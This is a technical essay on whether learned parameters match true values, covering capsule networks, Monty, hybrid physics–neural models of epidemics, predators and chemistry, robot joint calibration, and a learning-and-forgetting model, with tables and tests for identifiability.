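Kosiorek and colleagues built a stricter version and tested it on data whose true arrangement is known. They generated scenes of up to eleven points, the corners of up to two squares and one triangle. Each shape appeared with probability one half, at a random size, angle and position. The network received only the points' coordinates, with no information about the shapes or which points belonged together.

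Here the model predicts an object's parts from the object. An encoder produces three object capsules, each with a pose, and a decoder for each capsule supplies up to four offsets in the object's own frame. The program applies the pose to the offsets and compares the resulting points with the observed ones. Each offset is the sum of a learned fixed offset, which represents the object's average shape, and a deformation that depends on the input. A penalty keeps the deformation small. The fixed offsets are named parameters, and the deformation is a flexible component that can alter the shape they describe.

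Kosiorek and colleagues measured how often the network assigned a point to the wrong object. The best model had an error of 2.8 percent. A comparison network with the same encoder, but a decoder that predicted the points directly without an object frame, had an error of 26 percent at best. This is good evidence that an explicit frame helps to separate the shapes. An extra loss term that made every active capsule explain at least two points also helped, since the error was around 10 percent without it. The researchers did not compare the learned offsets with the corners of a true square or triangle, and a network could group the points perfectly even if the shapes it had learned were distorted.

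In *Inference and Learning for Generative Capsule Models*, Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2022) examined the constellation network's reconstructions of data from the same generator. In one scene, the network assigned every point correctly but reconstructed a square as a triangle. In another, it fitted an irregular quadrilateral to the corners of a square.

Their own model makes the frame explicit. Each object has a template, a list of corner positions in the object's frame. To place a template in a scene, the program needs a shift (t₁, t₂), a scale s and an angle θ. A corner at (p₁, p₂) then appears at

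x₁ = t₁ + p₁ s cos θ + p₂ s sin θ

x₂ = t₂ + p₂ s cos θ − p₁ s sin θ

These equations are linear in the four numbers t₁, t₂, s cos θ and s sin θ, so the best pose is easy to calculate once the matches between points and corners are known. The program alternates between estimating the matches and estimating the poses. Nazabal and colleagues found that this works much better if each corner can match only one point.

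The tests also included a simpler method called RANSAC. It takes two points in the scene, assumes they are two particular corners of a template, solves for the pose, and checks whether the remaining corners are where they should be. Two points are enough to solve for the pose because they have four coordinates and the pose has four unknowns. The table gives percentages for scenes with exact shapes and for scenes whose corners had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a square with sides of 2.

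| Method | Points assigned correctly, exact shapes | Points assigned correctly, noisy shapes | Whole scenes correct, exact shapes | Whole scenes correct, noisy shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation network | 82.8 | 62.3 | 36.5 | 3.3 |
| Templates, without one-to-one matching | 75.3 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Templates, with one-to-one matching | 89.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Templates, with RANSAC | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 84.3 |

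The comparison favors the three template methods, which received the true shapes, while the constellation network had to learn them. The 82.8 percent figure also looks much worse than the 2.8 percent error in the original experiment, partly because Nazabal and colleagues counted missing points too, so the network was penalized for predicting a corner that wasn't there.

### Comparing learned corners with true ones

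In a separate experiment, Nazabal and colleagues learned the templates from data. They trained on 64 noisy examples of a single shape, using one of the examples as the starting template. Because a template can be learned at any angle, they rotated it to fit the true shape before comparing the two. The table shows the average squared distance between learned and true corners. The learning procedure scales each template so that the corners' average squared distance from the centre is 1.

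| Shape | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.000041 | 0.0096 |
| Square | 0.00018 | 0.021 |

At the lower noise level, the typical corner is off by about 1 percent of its distance from the centre. A single noisy square would have an error of roughly 0.005 after the same alignment, so learning reduced the starting error by a factor of nearly 30. This counts as recovering an object's frame because the corner positions are stored numbers with known true values.

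The results at the higher noise level are less impressive than they look. A single noisy square has an error of about 0.03, and learning from 64 examples removed only about a third of that. If the program averages the examples, 2.5 times more noise should make the squared error about 6 times larger, but it grew more than a hundredfold for both shapes. Perhaps the program matched some corners to the wrong points or stopped too early. Bad luck could also explain the increase, since there is only one result for each shape and noise level.

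The experiment was also easy in other ways. Each scene contained a single shape, the parts were given as points, and the program learned by alternating two exact calculations instead of training a neural network by gradient descent. The result shows that this kind of frame can be recovered from such data, but not whether the constellation network recovers it from mixed scenes. The network's developers could have checked that with the same alignment.

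Nazabal and colleagues then tested the program on scenes of two to five faces, each made of five parts such as a nose and a mouth. A nose has a position, a size and an orientation, so a single vote determines the pose of the whole face. The program assigned every part to the right face in all scenes with two or three faces, in 99.2 percent of those with four and in 93.7 percent of those with five. It was given the parts and the layout of the face in advance, so this tests inference with a correct frame.

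### Parts that swap places when a digit turns

With real images, a network has to find the parts before it can relate them to an object. The full stacked capsule autoencoder learns small image templates, which look like pen strokes when it trains on handwritten digits, and predicts where each one goes. Without labels, it sorted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into classes with 98.7 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 25 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

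Nazabal and colleagues trained this system on rotated images of the digit 4, then turned a test image in steps of 45 degrees to see which template covered each stroke. A template that covered one stroke at some angles covered a different stroke at others, so the object–part relation can't be constant.

They suggest that the cause is symmetry. A straight stroke looks the same after half a turn, so its orientation is ambiguous, and if one template is a rotated copy of another, the network can use either. The digit then has several equally good descriptions. More training on the same images wouldn't help, because these descriptions are equivalent in the same sense as the settings of the two thermometer offsets. The high classification accuracy doesn't reveal this ambiguity, because a classifier only needs different digits to have different descriptions.

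### Whether routing forms a part-whole tree

The 2017 paper compares routing to carving a tree out of a fixed network. For every image, routing should assign each active part to a parent object in the layer above. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested this on 121 architectures with different numbers of layers and capsules. They used AffNIST (MNIST digits that have been rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted) and CIFAR10.

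They first tested how varied the routing was. For each capsule, they measured how much its coupling coefficients varied from image to image, and divided this by the variation of an ideal router, which always picks exactly one parent and picks each available parent equally often. They multiplied this ratio by the number of available parents to get a score, which they interpret as the expected number of targets. With four parents, the ideal router scores 4, and a capsule whose coefficients never change scores 0.

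The results below are for a network with four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten, averaged over ten training runs.

| Capsule layer | Capsules still alive | Routing score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.78 |
| Output | 10.0 | no further routing |

In the second and third layers, a capsule mostly kept the same parent whatever the image showed. In the fourth layer, about ten of the 16 capsules were dead, meaning they stayed close to zero for every image. In other architectures, up to 84 percent of a layer's capsules died. Mitterreiter and colleagues explain that dead capsules don't recover because the slope of the loss with respect to a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and the slope with respect to its activation is proportional to those weights. Once both are small, gradient descent can barely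 change either. A mass stored as the square of a parameter has the same problem when it reaches zero.

The second test changed the viewpoint by turning or stretching the digits. The length of a capsule's vector should indicate whether a part is present, so these changes should not affect it. But the correlation between the lengths before and after fell in every intermediate layer as the changes became stronger. The first capsule layer was also active for every image, so its capsules can't represent parts that only some digits have.

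I would be wrong to treat the routing score alone as proof that the tree is missing.

A nose always belongs to a face, so a nose capsule with a constant parent would be routing correctly. The score would be evidence against the tree only if different objects share parts, as digits share strokes. The dead capsules and the dependence on viewpoint are stronger evidence, because no version of the part-whole idea predicts them. Networks with fixed, uniform coupling also classified better than those with routing, so the classification results give no reason to think the routing found real parts.

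### Changing one number in a capsule

Researchers can also find out what a capsule represents by changing one of its numbers and having the network's decoder draw the result. *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) applies this test to the sixteen numbers of each digit capsule. Earlier studies had varied each number by up to 0.25 in either direction, but Tawalbeh and Oramas first measured the values that occur in practice and used their whole range, which was −0.55 to 0.5 on MNIST.

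A single number often changed both the digit's rotation and its thickness, and the same number could control different features in different digits. So nobody can label one of the capsule's sixteen numbers "angle" and compare it with the true angle, though the capsule as a whole may still contain the angle. Multiplying the sixteen numbers by an invertible matrix and reversing this in the decoder would leave every drawing the same, but each number would then affect several features.

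Tawalbeh and Oramas also kept only the units that seemed most relevant, 35 filters and ten part capsules, and silenced the rest. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1 to 95.1 percent when they chose the capsules without reference to the predicted class, and to 78.5 percent when they worked backwards from the predicted class. The digits 1 and 7 shared four of their ten most relevant capsules. This could be because some capsules detect strokes that both digits contain, or because the capsules respond to general similarity between the images. On CIFAR10, accuracy rose from 84.3 to over 99 percent after most units had been silenced, an odd result that casts some doubt on the selection procedure. They conclude that the representations may be less disentangled, and less closely tied to parts and wholes, than the literature commonly states.

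A later kind of capsule stores its pose as a 4 by 4 matrix, the format that computer graphics uses for positions and orientations. A vote is the product of this pose matrix and a learned 4 by 4 matrix, as in the face example. In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas changed the entries of the pose matrix one at a time. One entry controlled the curve at the top of a 7, another the length of the bottom curve of a 5, and a third how open the top of a 4 was. They conclude that the matrix describes the configuration of a digit's features but not necessarily a physical pose. "Pose matrix" is therefore the kind of wishful name McDermott complained about, at least for networks trained on digits.

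The routing coefficients in these networks do affect the output. Bondarenko and colleagues ranked the capsules by how strongly their coefficients favoured particular parents, then silenced the lowest-ranked 14, 42 and 58 percent in three successive layers. Accuracy fell from 97 to 91 percent. The ranking evidently identifies capsules that matter for classification, but those capsules need not represent parts of a digit.

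### Stricter transforms and stronger trees

Before most of these tests appeared, researchers had already tried to bring capsules closer to the original idea. One approach was to restrict the transforms. In 2020, Barış Özcan, Furkan Kınlı and Furkan Kıraç introduced quaternion capsules, which store both the poses and the learned transforms as quaternions, so that every vote involves a proper rotation. They reported better results on new viewpoints with fewer parameters. The restriction removes the objection that the matrices could be anything, but a learned rotation may still differ from the true one between a part and its object, just as R(a) is always a rotation but can have the wrong angle.

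Restricting the transforms too much can also reduce accuracy. Kosiorek and colleagues compared their usual transforms, which include shear, with a version limited to rotation, shift and uniform scaling. On digits placed at random positions, accuracy fell from 98.7 percent with the usual transforms to 95.9 percent with the limited version. The slant in handwriting is a shear, so the limited version probably had to represent slanted strokes in some other way.

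The other approach tries to make the trees clearer. In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) rounded the coupling coefficients to a few levels and counted the distinct patterns. A trained capsule network produced 8,147 patterns for the 10,000 MNIST test images, so most images had a "tree" of their own. The average entropy within a class, a measure of this variety, was 9.41 bits, and the maximum for a class of about a thousand images is close to 10. Renzulli and colleagues reduced the entropy by pruning, which sets many of the transform weights to zero, and reported no loss of accuracy.

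Renzulli and colleagues treat couplings that vary a lot within a class as a fault. Mitterreiter and colleagues applied nearly the opposite standard a year later, faulting couplings that hardly vary between images. Both standards can hold if the right tree is stable within a class and differs between classes, but neither measure shows whether a coupling joins a real part to the object it belongs to. Renzulli and colleagues note that a network with a single round of routing has an entropy of exactly zero, because it couples every part equally to every object. A direct test would need images with labelled parts, such as scenes from a simulator, and would check whether each part couples most strongly to its true parent.

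The negative results are also limited in scope. Mitterreiter and colleagues studied the 2017 type of routing and expect similar problems in other networks that use the same kind of coefficients. Their criticism does not apply to the stacked capsule autoencoder, which has no iterative routing, though that network still has the problem of parts swapping places.

### Inferring a viewpoint with the weights frozen

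In 2021, Mahdi Sadeghi, Martin Butz and colleagues at the University of Tübingen published a different approach to the same problem. They trained a network to predict movements, such as a person walking, from a standard viewpoint. Then they froze the weights and showed it similar movements from a new viewpoint, with the input features in a scrambled order. Three sets of adjustable numbers transformed the input before it reached the network: a rotation, a translation, and a binding matrix that assigned each observed feature to one of the inputs the network was trained on. Gradient descent adjusted these numbers to reduce the prediction error.

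Gradient descent finds the rotation much as it found the angle of the camera above the table. The camera's angle was a weight with one true value, whereas the rotation, translation and binding are states inferred anew for each recording. The researchers reported that the procedure solved both problems for the kinds of movement the network had learned.

Every input passes through the inferred rotation before reaching the network, so the rotation has a clear effect. If it matches the viewpoint the experimenter set, this shows that the trained network contains enough information about the standard viewpoint to guide the search, but it doesn't identify any weight that holds the viewpoint.

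Low prediction error still doesn't show which of several equivalent settings is correct. In later work, the Tübingen group used the silhouette of a spinning dancer, a well-known illusion in which people see her turn either clockwise or anticlockwise. The silhouette fits both interpretations, and the network could settle on either. If the dancer is a computer model, only one direction is correct, but the silhouette isn't enough to determine which.

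### Monty's stored object models

Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project, uses explicit object frames that it doesn't learn by gradient descent. As a small sensor moves over an object, Monty stores what it senses at each location, in coordinates fixed to the object. To recognise an object, it keeps a list of hypotheses and gathers evidence for or against them with every movement. Each hypothesis consists of an object, a location on it and a rotation.

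Suppose Monty has stored a cup with a handle at (0, −1) and a smooth wall at (1, 0). The sensor starts at the centre and moves by (1, 0) in the room. If the cup has its stored orientation, the sensor should now be at (1, 0) in the cup's frame and detect a smooth wall. If the cup has been turned by 90 degrees, the same movement leads to (0, −1) in the cup's frame, and the sensor should detect the handle. Detecting the handle is evidence that the cup has been turned. Monty needs the stored frame at every step to predict what the sensor will detect.

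In 2025, Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested how well Monty recognised the YCB objects, a standard set of household items, and inferred their rotations. They reported that its object models generalised well to new conditions and that it could detect symmetries. The inferred rotation is again a state, relative to the orientation in which Monty learned the object.

Scores for inferred orientation have to account for symmetry. A plain bowl looks the same after any turn about its vertical axis, so an inferred turn of 120 degrees isn't a mistake even if the true turn was zero. The usual remedy is to take the smallest error over all orientations that look the same. This also lowers the error of random guesses. A random turn about a known axis is wrong by 90 degrees on average for an object with no symmetry, but by only 22.5 degrees for a square box that looks the same after every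 quarter turn. An error of 20 degrees would therefore be quite good for an object with no symmetry and close to chance for the box.

### Correct frames and frames in use

Of these systems, only the templates of Nazabal and colleagues have stored positions that were compared with the true positions and found to be nearly correct, and only at the lower noise level. For the Tübingen networks and Monty, the evidence is instead that they infer a correct pose for each new case.

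| System | What the researchers compared with the truth | Whether predictions depend on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Learned templates | Stored corner positions | Yes, by design |
| Constellation network | Assignment of points to objects | Yes, by design, but the deformation can alter the shape |
| Capsule networks with routing | Class labels | They depend on the votes, which need not be geometric |
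| Tübingen networks | Inferred viewpoint and feature assignment | Yes, by design |
| Monty | Inferred object and rotation | Yes, by design |

Another measurement would add the most for the constellation network, because its fixed offsets are already stored as weights and the true squares and triangles are known. A researcher could align the offsets with the true shapes and report the distance between them, then switch off the deformation and measure how much worse the predictions become. If the offsets were wrong and the predictions were good only with the deformation on, the deformation would be supplying the shape that the offsets are supposed to describe.

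## When a flexible part of the network does the parameter's work

The constellation network's deformation can correct a shape whose stored corners are wrong, and every hybrid model carries the same risk. A hybrid model adds a flexible component, usually an ordinary neural network, to a structured part, so that effects missing from the designer's equation don't spoil the predictions. For the camera above the table, the hybrid version is

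f(x) = R(a)x + b + g(x)

where g is an unrestricted network. The true angle is still 30 degrees and the true offset (2, −1). But take any other angle and offset, say 75 degrees and (0, 0). Then

g(x) = (R(30°) − R(75°))x + (2, −1)

makes every prediction exact. All angles and offsets have become equivalent settings, and no amount of excitation can separate them.

Gradient descent still settles on one of them. Suppose g consists of a free matrix W and a constant c, and all the parameters start at zero. Like the thermometer's two offsets, b and c each supply half of the total offset, so b stops at (1, −0.5). The angle stops at about 20 degrees, and W supplies the rest. The loss reaches zero with a nonzero g, although this camera had no unmodelled effect for g to fit.

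### Keeping the flexible component small

The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of g. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, introduced the standard version, called APHYNITY. It applies to systems whose state X changes over time:

dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X)

F_p is the known equation with its unknown constants, and F_a is a neural network. The goal of training is to find the smallest F_a that still lets the model reproduce the observed trajectories. In practice, the program minimises the size of F_a plus λ times the trajectory error, and raises λ during training.

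This works for the camera as long as it has no unmodelled effect, because g can be zero only at the true angle and offset. More generally, Yin and colleagues prove that there is a single best split if every possible system has exactly one nearest member in the family of equations F_p, and the learned equation is then that member. Convex families, in which the average of two members is always another member, generally meet this condition. Offsets meet it, but rotations don't because they are all equally near to the zero matrix, which is the average of a turn by 0 degrees and a turn by 180 degrees. This exception rarely matters, because a camera that roughly rotates its input still has only one nearest rotation.

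The bigger trouble is that the nearest equation need not have the true constants. Suppose the lens distorts the image, adding 0.5x₁² to the first coordinate of y, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. If the positions follow a normal distribution with unit variance, this distortion has mean (0.5, 0) and is otherwise uncorrelated with x. To fit the data exactly, g has to make up the difference, and its mean squared size is

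4(1 − cos(a − 30°)) + |b − (2.5, −1)|² + 0.5

The smallest possible g therefore leaves the angle at 30 degrees and the offset at (2.5, −1). With the true offset of (2, −1), the size of g would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. The penalty moves the constant part of the distortion into b.

Fitting R(a)x + b alone by least squares also gives (2.5, −1). So in this example, adding g makes the predictions much better but leaves the error in the offset unchanged.

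Yin and colleagues nevertheless found large improvements in the parameters themselves. They simulated three systems, left a term out of each equation, and measured the average error of the remaining constants.

| System | Missing term | Parameter error, equation alone (percent) | Parameter error with penalised network (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diffusing chemicals | Reactions | 67.6 | 2.3 |
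| Wave | Damping | 10.4 | 0.31 |
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2 | 4.0 |

The results probably differ from the camera's because these models predict whole trajectories. A missing term pushes the predicted path further off at every step, so fitting the equation alone distorts its constants to keep the path near the data. When a network corrects the path, the constants only have to match the rate of change at each moment. The pendulum is also an easy case. Friction depends on velocity, which is uncorrelated with the pull of gravity over a full swing, so the closest frictionless pendulum has nearly the right period.

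Even without the penalty, the hybrid model's error on the diffusion rates was only 6.4 percent. Most of the improvement over the equation alone came from adding a flexible component.

The size of F_a roughly indicates how much the equation lacks. For the pendulum, it was 132 when friction was missing and 8.5 when the equation was complete. It can understate how much is missing, though. In the camera example, the lens effect has a size of 0.75, but g has a size of only 0.5 after the penalty.

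### A birth rate that the network absorbed

Giampiccolo, Reali and colleagues (2024), in *Robust parameter estimation and identifiability analysis with hybrid neural ordinary differential equations*, show the penalty failing on a simple ecological model. Prey y₁ and predators y₂ change at the rates

dy₁/dt = αy₁ − βy₁y₂

dy₂/dt = γy₁y₂ − δy₂

The researchers replaced both interaction terms with a neural network that receives the two populations, and tried to learn the prey's birth rate α from 21 simulated observations. The true value was 1.3 per year. The learned value was 0.80 from clean data and 0.74 from noisy data, and both models fitted the observations well. The network can add any multiple of y₁ to the first equation, so it can make up for any error in α.

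Giampiccolo and colleagues then fixed α at each of 50 values between 0.013 and 3 and retrained the network each time, which amounts to profiling α. Below 2, the value of α had no visible effect on the fit. Over the whole range, the correlation between α and the prediction error was −0.04 on clean data and 0.29 on noisy data.

They also computed the size of the network's contribution at each of these values, the quantity a penalty would be based on. The contribution was not smallest at the true birth rate, for the same reason as in the lens example. Predation only removes prey, so a birth rate that is too low already accounts for part of it. With β = 0.9 and the predator population at 1, prey increase at 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 per head, so with a birth rate of 0.4 the network would need to contribute nothing at that moment.

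Another kind of penalty requires the outputs of the network and the structured part to be uncorrelated. It doesn't help with an offset, because adding a constant to g doesn't change any correlation. Giampiccolo and colleagues point out that the result depends on which penalty the designer chooses.

They check each parameter after training instead of adding a penalty. Their sensitivity analysis includes the network's weights. If a named parameter has a large enough component along the directions that hardly change the outputs, they classify it as non-identifiable. The other parameters involved in those directions compensate for it, and for α these were the network's weights.

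The table gives the results for clean data from three simulated systems. The apoptosis model has eight chemicals and describes the chemistry of cell death, and the glycolysis model has seven and describes how yeast breaks down sugar. In both, the network replaced the whole equation for one chemical.

| System | Measured | Classified as identifiable | Largest error among these (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
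| Predator and prey | Both populations | 0 of 1 | – |
| Apoptosis | All eight chemicals | 2 of 9 | 0.38 |
| Apoptosis, two rates fixed at their true values | All eight chemicals | 4 of 7 | 0.29 |
| Apoptosis, two rates fixed at their true values | Two chemicals | 3 of 7 | 0.17 |
| Glycolysis | All seven chemicals | 13 of 13 | 1.94 |

Seven apoptosis rates were not recovered, and some were wrong by a factor of 50 or more. The parameter changes that left the outputs unchanged involved no network weights, which suggests that the network did not cause these errors. The rate at which two molecules bind, k₁, traded off against the rate at which they separate, and a second pair of rates did the same. Even without a network, the original equations identify only five of the nine rates from the same measurements.

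Fixing one rate from each pair made k₁ identifiable, with an error of 0.14 percent. When the researchers measured only two of the chemicals, k₁ became unidentifiable again, this time because of the network. In the remaining equations, k₁ is always multiplied by the concentration that the network controls. If nobody measures that concentration, the network can halve it while k₁ doubles, leaving their product unchanged, much as the sticking constant and the gas concentration could offset each other in the coating study.

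With 5 percent noise in the glycolysis data, one parameter became non-identifiable and the errors in the others reached 52.6 percent. The researchers repeated the estimation with the complete equations and no network, which is easy to do in a simulation. The errors were similar, which indicates that they came from the noise rather than the network.

### Training in stages, narrowing the network and pruning it

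A designer can also train the structured part first, freeze it, and let g fit only what remains. This prevents g from fitting effects that the parameter should represent, but the parameter can still fit effects that belong in g. For the camera with the distorting lens, the first stage ends at (2.5, −1), the same offset as with the penalty. For the diffusing chemicals, freezing the rates after the first stage would have kept the 67.6 percent error.

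Staged training is much more attractive when there are data without the unmodelled effect. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, simulated two interacting species whose influence on each other changes over time. Data on each species growing alone constrain its growth rate and the largest population its environment can support, before a network has to learn the interactions from mixed cultures. The four learned constants had confidence intervals of under 10 percent either way, but the paper doesn't list their true values, so the parameter error can't be calculated from it. The same approach should make it possible to recover the prey's birth rate if some of the data cover prey without predators and the network's output is multiplied by y₂, so that it vanishes when there are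 no predators.

That multiplication limits g, which a designer can do by restricting its inputs or its form. If g receives only the temperature of the lens, it can't reproduce a rotation, because a rotation depends on x, but it can still reproduce an offset. Requiring g(0) = 0 is better for recovering the offset. The model's output at x = 0 is then b, and since the distortion 0.5x₁² is also zero there, the learned offset is correct, at (2, −1). But the designer has to know that the lens has no distortion at the centre. If it does, the learned offset will include that distortion.

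The last remedy is to prune g. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto list the network's weights with the named parameters and calculate a confidence interval for each. They use these intervals, along with fit and simplicity, to choose the network's size. In some cases they then delete weights that are both smaller than 0.1 and uncertain by more than 100 percent, and retrain the rest.

They tried this on an oscillator, with one equation known and a network in place of the other. Using a second experiment without changing the total amount of data reduced the widest interval from 881 to 278 percent, and pruning reduced it to 84 percent. Those intervals are for weights, which have no true values, so the reduction is evidence that the network is better determined but little evidence about named parameters. Pruning by this rule also wouldn't have helped the first hybrid camera, because the constant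 c had taken over half of the offset, (1, −0.5), and both of its components are too large to delete.

### An epidemic with a changing transmission rate

The clearest test of the identifiability-aware method is a simulated epidemic. Infected people recover at a constant rate of 0.1 per day, while the transmission rate rises and falls over time. The only observed quantity is the number of infected people. A network computes the transmission rate from the time, and the recovery rate is a named parameter. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto compared their method with a conventional hybrid model, whose network they chose by its prediction errors. The table gives errors as percentages of each quantity's range.

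| Model | Simulated outbreaks | Error in infections | Error in transmission rate | Learned recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 34 parameters | 2 | up to 1.10 | 20.35 | 0.101 |
| Identifiability-aware, 8 parameters | 1 | 0.009 | 6.2 | 0.098 |
| Identifiability-aware, 8 parameters | 2 | below 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.100 |

The conventional model estimated the recovery rate accurately but not the transmission rate. The accuracy of the recovery rate may be partly due to the model's loss function, which penalized biologically implausible values.

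Network size doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods. With conventional training, a network as small as the identifiability-aware one did even worse, with an error of 36.5 percent in the transmission rate. The identifiability-aware method also searches for parameter values globally, while the conventional one follows the gradient from its starting point. Some of the error that seems to come from a flexible network compensating for a wrong parameter value may instead come from training that stopped at a poor solution.

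The confidence interval from the single outbreak was misleadingly narrow. Infections fitted almost perfectly, but the learned recovery rate was 2 percent too low, well outside its interval of 0.23 percent either way. Such an interval describes only the area near the learned value, so it can miss a better combination of recovery and transmission rates further away. Adding a second outbreak with different starting numbers corrected the recovery rate, but following the first one for longer did not.

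### Did the robot policy calibrate its joints?

In robotics, researchers sometimes give the flexible component the parameter's name. In *Implicit Kinematic Policies*, Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robot arms to imitate demonstrations. Their network scores each candidate action using a camera image, and the robot carries out the action with the best score. The network receives each action both as joint angles and as the resulting positions of the arm's links, which a forward-kinematics layer calculates.

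The researchers then gave each of the six joints of a simulated UR5e arm a constant sensor error of less than 2 degrees. Two degrees at a shoulder joint move a hand 0.8 metres away by 28 millimetres, enough to ruin a precise insertion. To let the network correct this, they added trainable layers Δ before the kinematics:

positions = FK(angles + Δ(angles))

They suggest that one can interpret this as automatic calibration of the sensors. The table shows how often each policy succeeded after 1,000 demonstrations.

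| Information about the action | Sweeping (percent) | Block insertion (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Joint angles only | 46.3 | 85.2 |
| Both, with Δ | 84.5 | 92.4 |

Ganapathi and colleagues never compared the learned correction with the true sensor errors, although they had set those errors themselves. They also report no run that used both kinds of information without Δ, so the better results could come from the combination alone. On sweeping, the policy with badly calibrated joints did almost as well as the same kind of policy with accurate joints, which succeeded 85.9 percent of the time. This shows that the policy copes with bad calibration, but not whether it does so by calibrating the joints.

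The corrections from Δ may not match the true joint errors. Δ is a network that depends on the joint angles, so it can give a different correction in every posture, while the true error is one constant per joint. The scoring network that follows it is also flexible and still receives the uncorrected angles, so it could compensate for the error itself. For the base joint, training does little to push the correction toward the true error, because a wrong correction there rotates all the calculated positions about the base by the same angle, and the scoring network can learn the task just as well in the rotated frame.

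The missing comparison would take a few minutes. Someone could feed in the postures from the demonstrations, record Δ for each joint, and check whether it stays constant and cancels the simulated error. The base joint would need an alignment first, or it should be left out.

### Tests that a builder can run

When the true value is known, the most direct test is to freeze the parameter at that value and retrain everything else, then do the same with a clearly wrong value. If both runs predict as well as the original, the parameter's value doesn't affect how well the model can predict, and any match with the truth was luck. The unpenalised hybrid camera would fail this test because it can reach zero loss at every angle. If the true value predicts clearly better than the learned one, training had got stuck at a poor solution. If it predicts worse, the learned value was probably compensating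 for something missing from the equation. For a penalised model, the comparison should include the penalty. With the distorting lens, both offsets allow perfect predictions and only the size of g differs.

A second test shifts the parameter after training and checks whether the outputs change as the equation implies. In R(a)x + b + g(x), they always do. Adding 0.1 to the first component of b moves that component of every prediction by 0.1, even if b is wrong because g supplies half of the offset. This test is therefore informative only when the parameter's effect passes through further trainable layers, as it does in the robot policy. Adding one degree to Δ for one joint should make a policy that relies on the corrected positions choose a reading about one degree lower for that joint. If its choice hardly changes, it is using the raw angles.

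Shifting a parameter is a stricter test if the rest of the network can adjust to compensate. Giampiccolo and colleagues tested the prey's birth rate, α, with and without this adjustment. Changing α alone by 10 percent visibly altered the predicted populations, so the model did use it. When they also moved the weights in the direction that compensated for the change, the predictions stayed nearly the same. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the birth rate was well determined.

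The third test is to remove g. With the first hybrid camera, which stopped at 20 degrees and an offset of (1, −0.5), removing g raises the loss from zero to about 0.66. Training R(a)x + b alone then brings the loss back to zero, which shows that g was fitting something the parameters could have fitted. But the loss right after removal doesn't show which offset is correct. With the distorting lens, that loss is 0.25 at the wrong offset of (2.5, −1) and 0.375 at the true one, because the data still contain the distortion that g was added to fit.

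Yin and colleagues avoided this by also removing the missing effect from the comparison. They simulated diffusion without reactions, once with the true rates and once with the learned ones. The chemicals spread almost correctly with the hybrid model's rates, but too slowly with those learned from the equation alone. The equivalent in a real experiment is a recording made without the unmodelled effect, such as one of prey without predators or one from a camera with a better lens in the same mount.

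## Controls that separate recovery from coincidence

Often the data existed before the model, so nobody can make a recording without the unmodelled effect. School records, for example, contain whatever exercises the students happened to do, and nobody can measure a student's true rate of forgetting to compare with the learned one. Designers usually compare the parameter with a related quantity instead, such as the difficulty of each topic, and treat a strong correlation as a sign that the parameter is right.

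Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 this way in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*. They then ran a series of controls and concluded that the correlation wasn't evidence of forgetting.

### An equation for learning and forgetting

The model represents a student's mastery of a topic by a number k between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

dk/dt = a(1 − k) − Λk

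Here a is how strongly practice raises mastery, k, and the factor 1 − k makes the gains smaller as mastery approaches 1. The forgetting rate is λ. When practice stops, a is zero and mastery decays exponentially, so at a rate of 0.07 per day it halves in about ten days.

The push on topic i can come from practice on any topic j:

aᵢ = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ(1 − exp(−αⱼpⱼ))

The intensity of practice is pⱼ, and αⱼ determines how soon extra practice stops helping. The entry Aᵢⱼ is how much practising topic j improves topic i, so a positive entry could mean that work on fractions helps with percentages. The program stores A in a form that excludes negative entries. The named parameters are Λ, α and A.

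Mastery is hidden, and the records contain only right and wrong answers. The model computes the chance of a right answer as 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

z = β(k − ½) − δ

The model also learns a difficulty δ and a slope β for each topic, where β measures how strongly answers depend on mastery. Kostanian and Beklaryan call the model Cognitive-PINN, after physics-informed neural networks, but they build the equation into the model instead of using a penalty. The model has no unrestricted network that could account for the effects of forgetting in place of the forgetting rate, but δ can account for some of them.

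### Recovery from a designed schedule

Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that, for two topics, observing mastery determines all eight parameters if the schedule includes a rest from all practice and, for each topic, a period in which students practise only that topic at varying intensity.

The proof gives a formula for every parameter. During the rest period, only forgetting changes mastery, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 over ten days gives Λ = ln(2)/10, or about 0.07 per day. Once Λ is known, the change in mastery during isolated practice gives the push a. If the push is 0.2 at intensity 1 and 0.3 at intensity 2, the ratio of the second to the first is 1.5. This ratio equals 1 + exp(−α), so α is about 0.69 and A is 0.4. With a single intensity, many pairs of α and A would give the same push. The other topic's mastery during the same period shows how much practice transfers to it.

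On simulated data, these formulas recovered the parameters with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. But the formulas need noise-free mastery values as input, which no school can measure. Adding noise of amplitude 0.01 to those values raised the error to 18 percent, and noise of amplitude 0.05 raised it to 34 times the size of the true values. The exact recovery is therefore a good check of the algebra, but little evidence of how accurate estimates from real answers would be.

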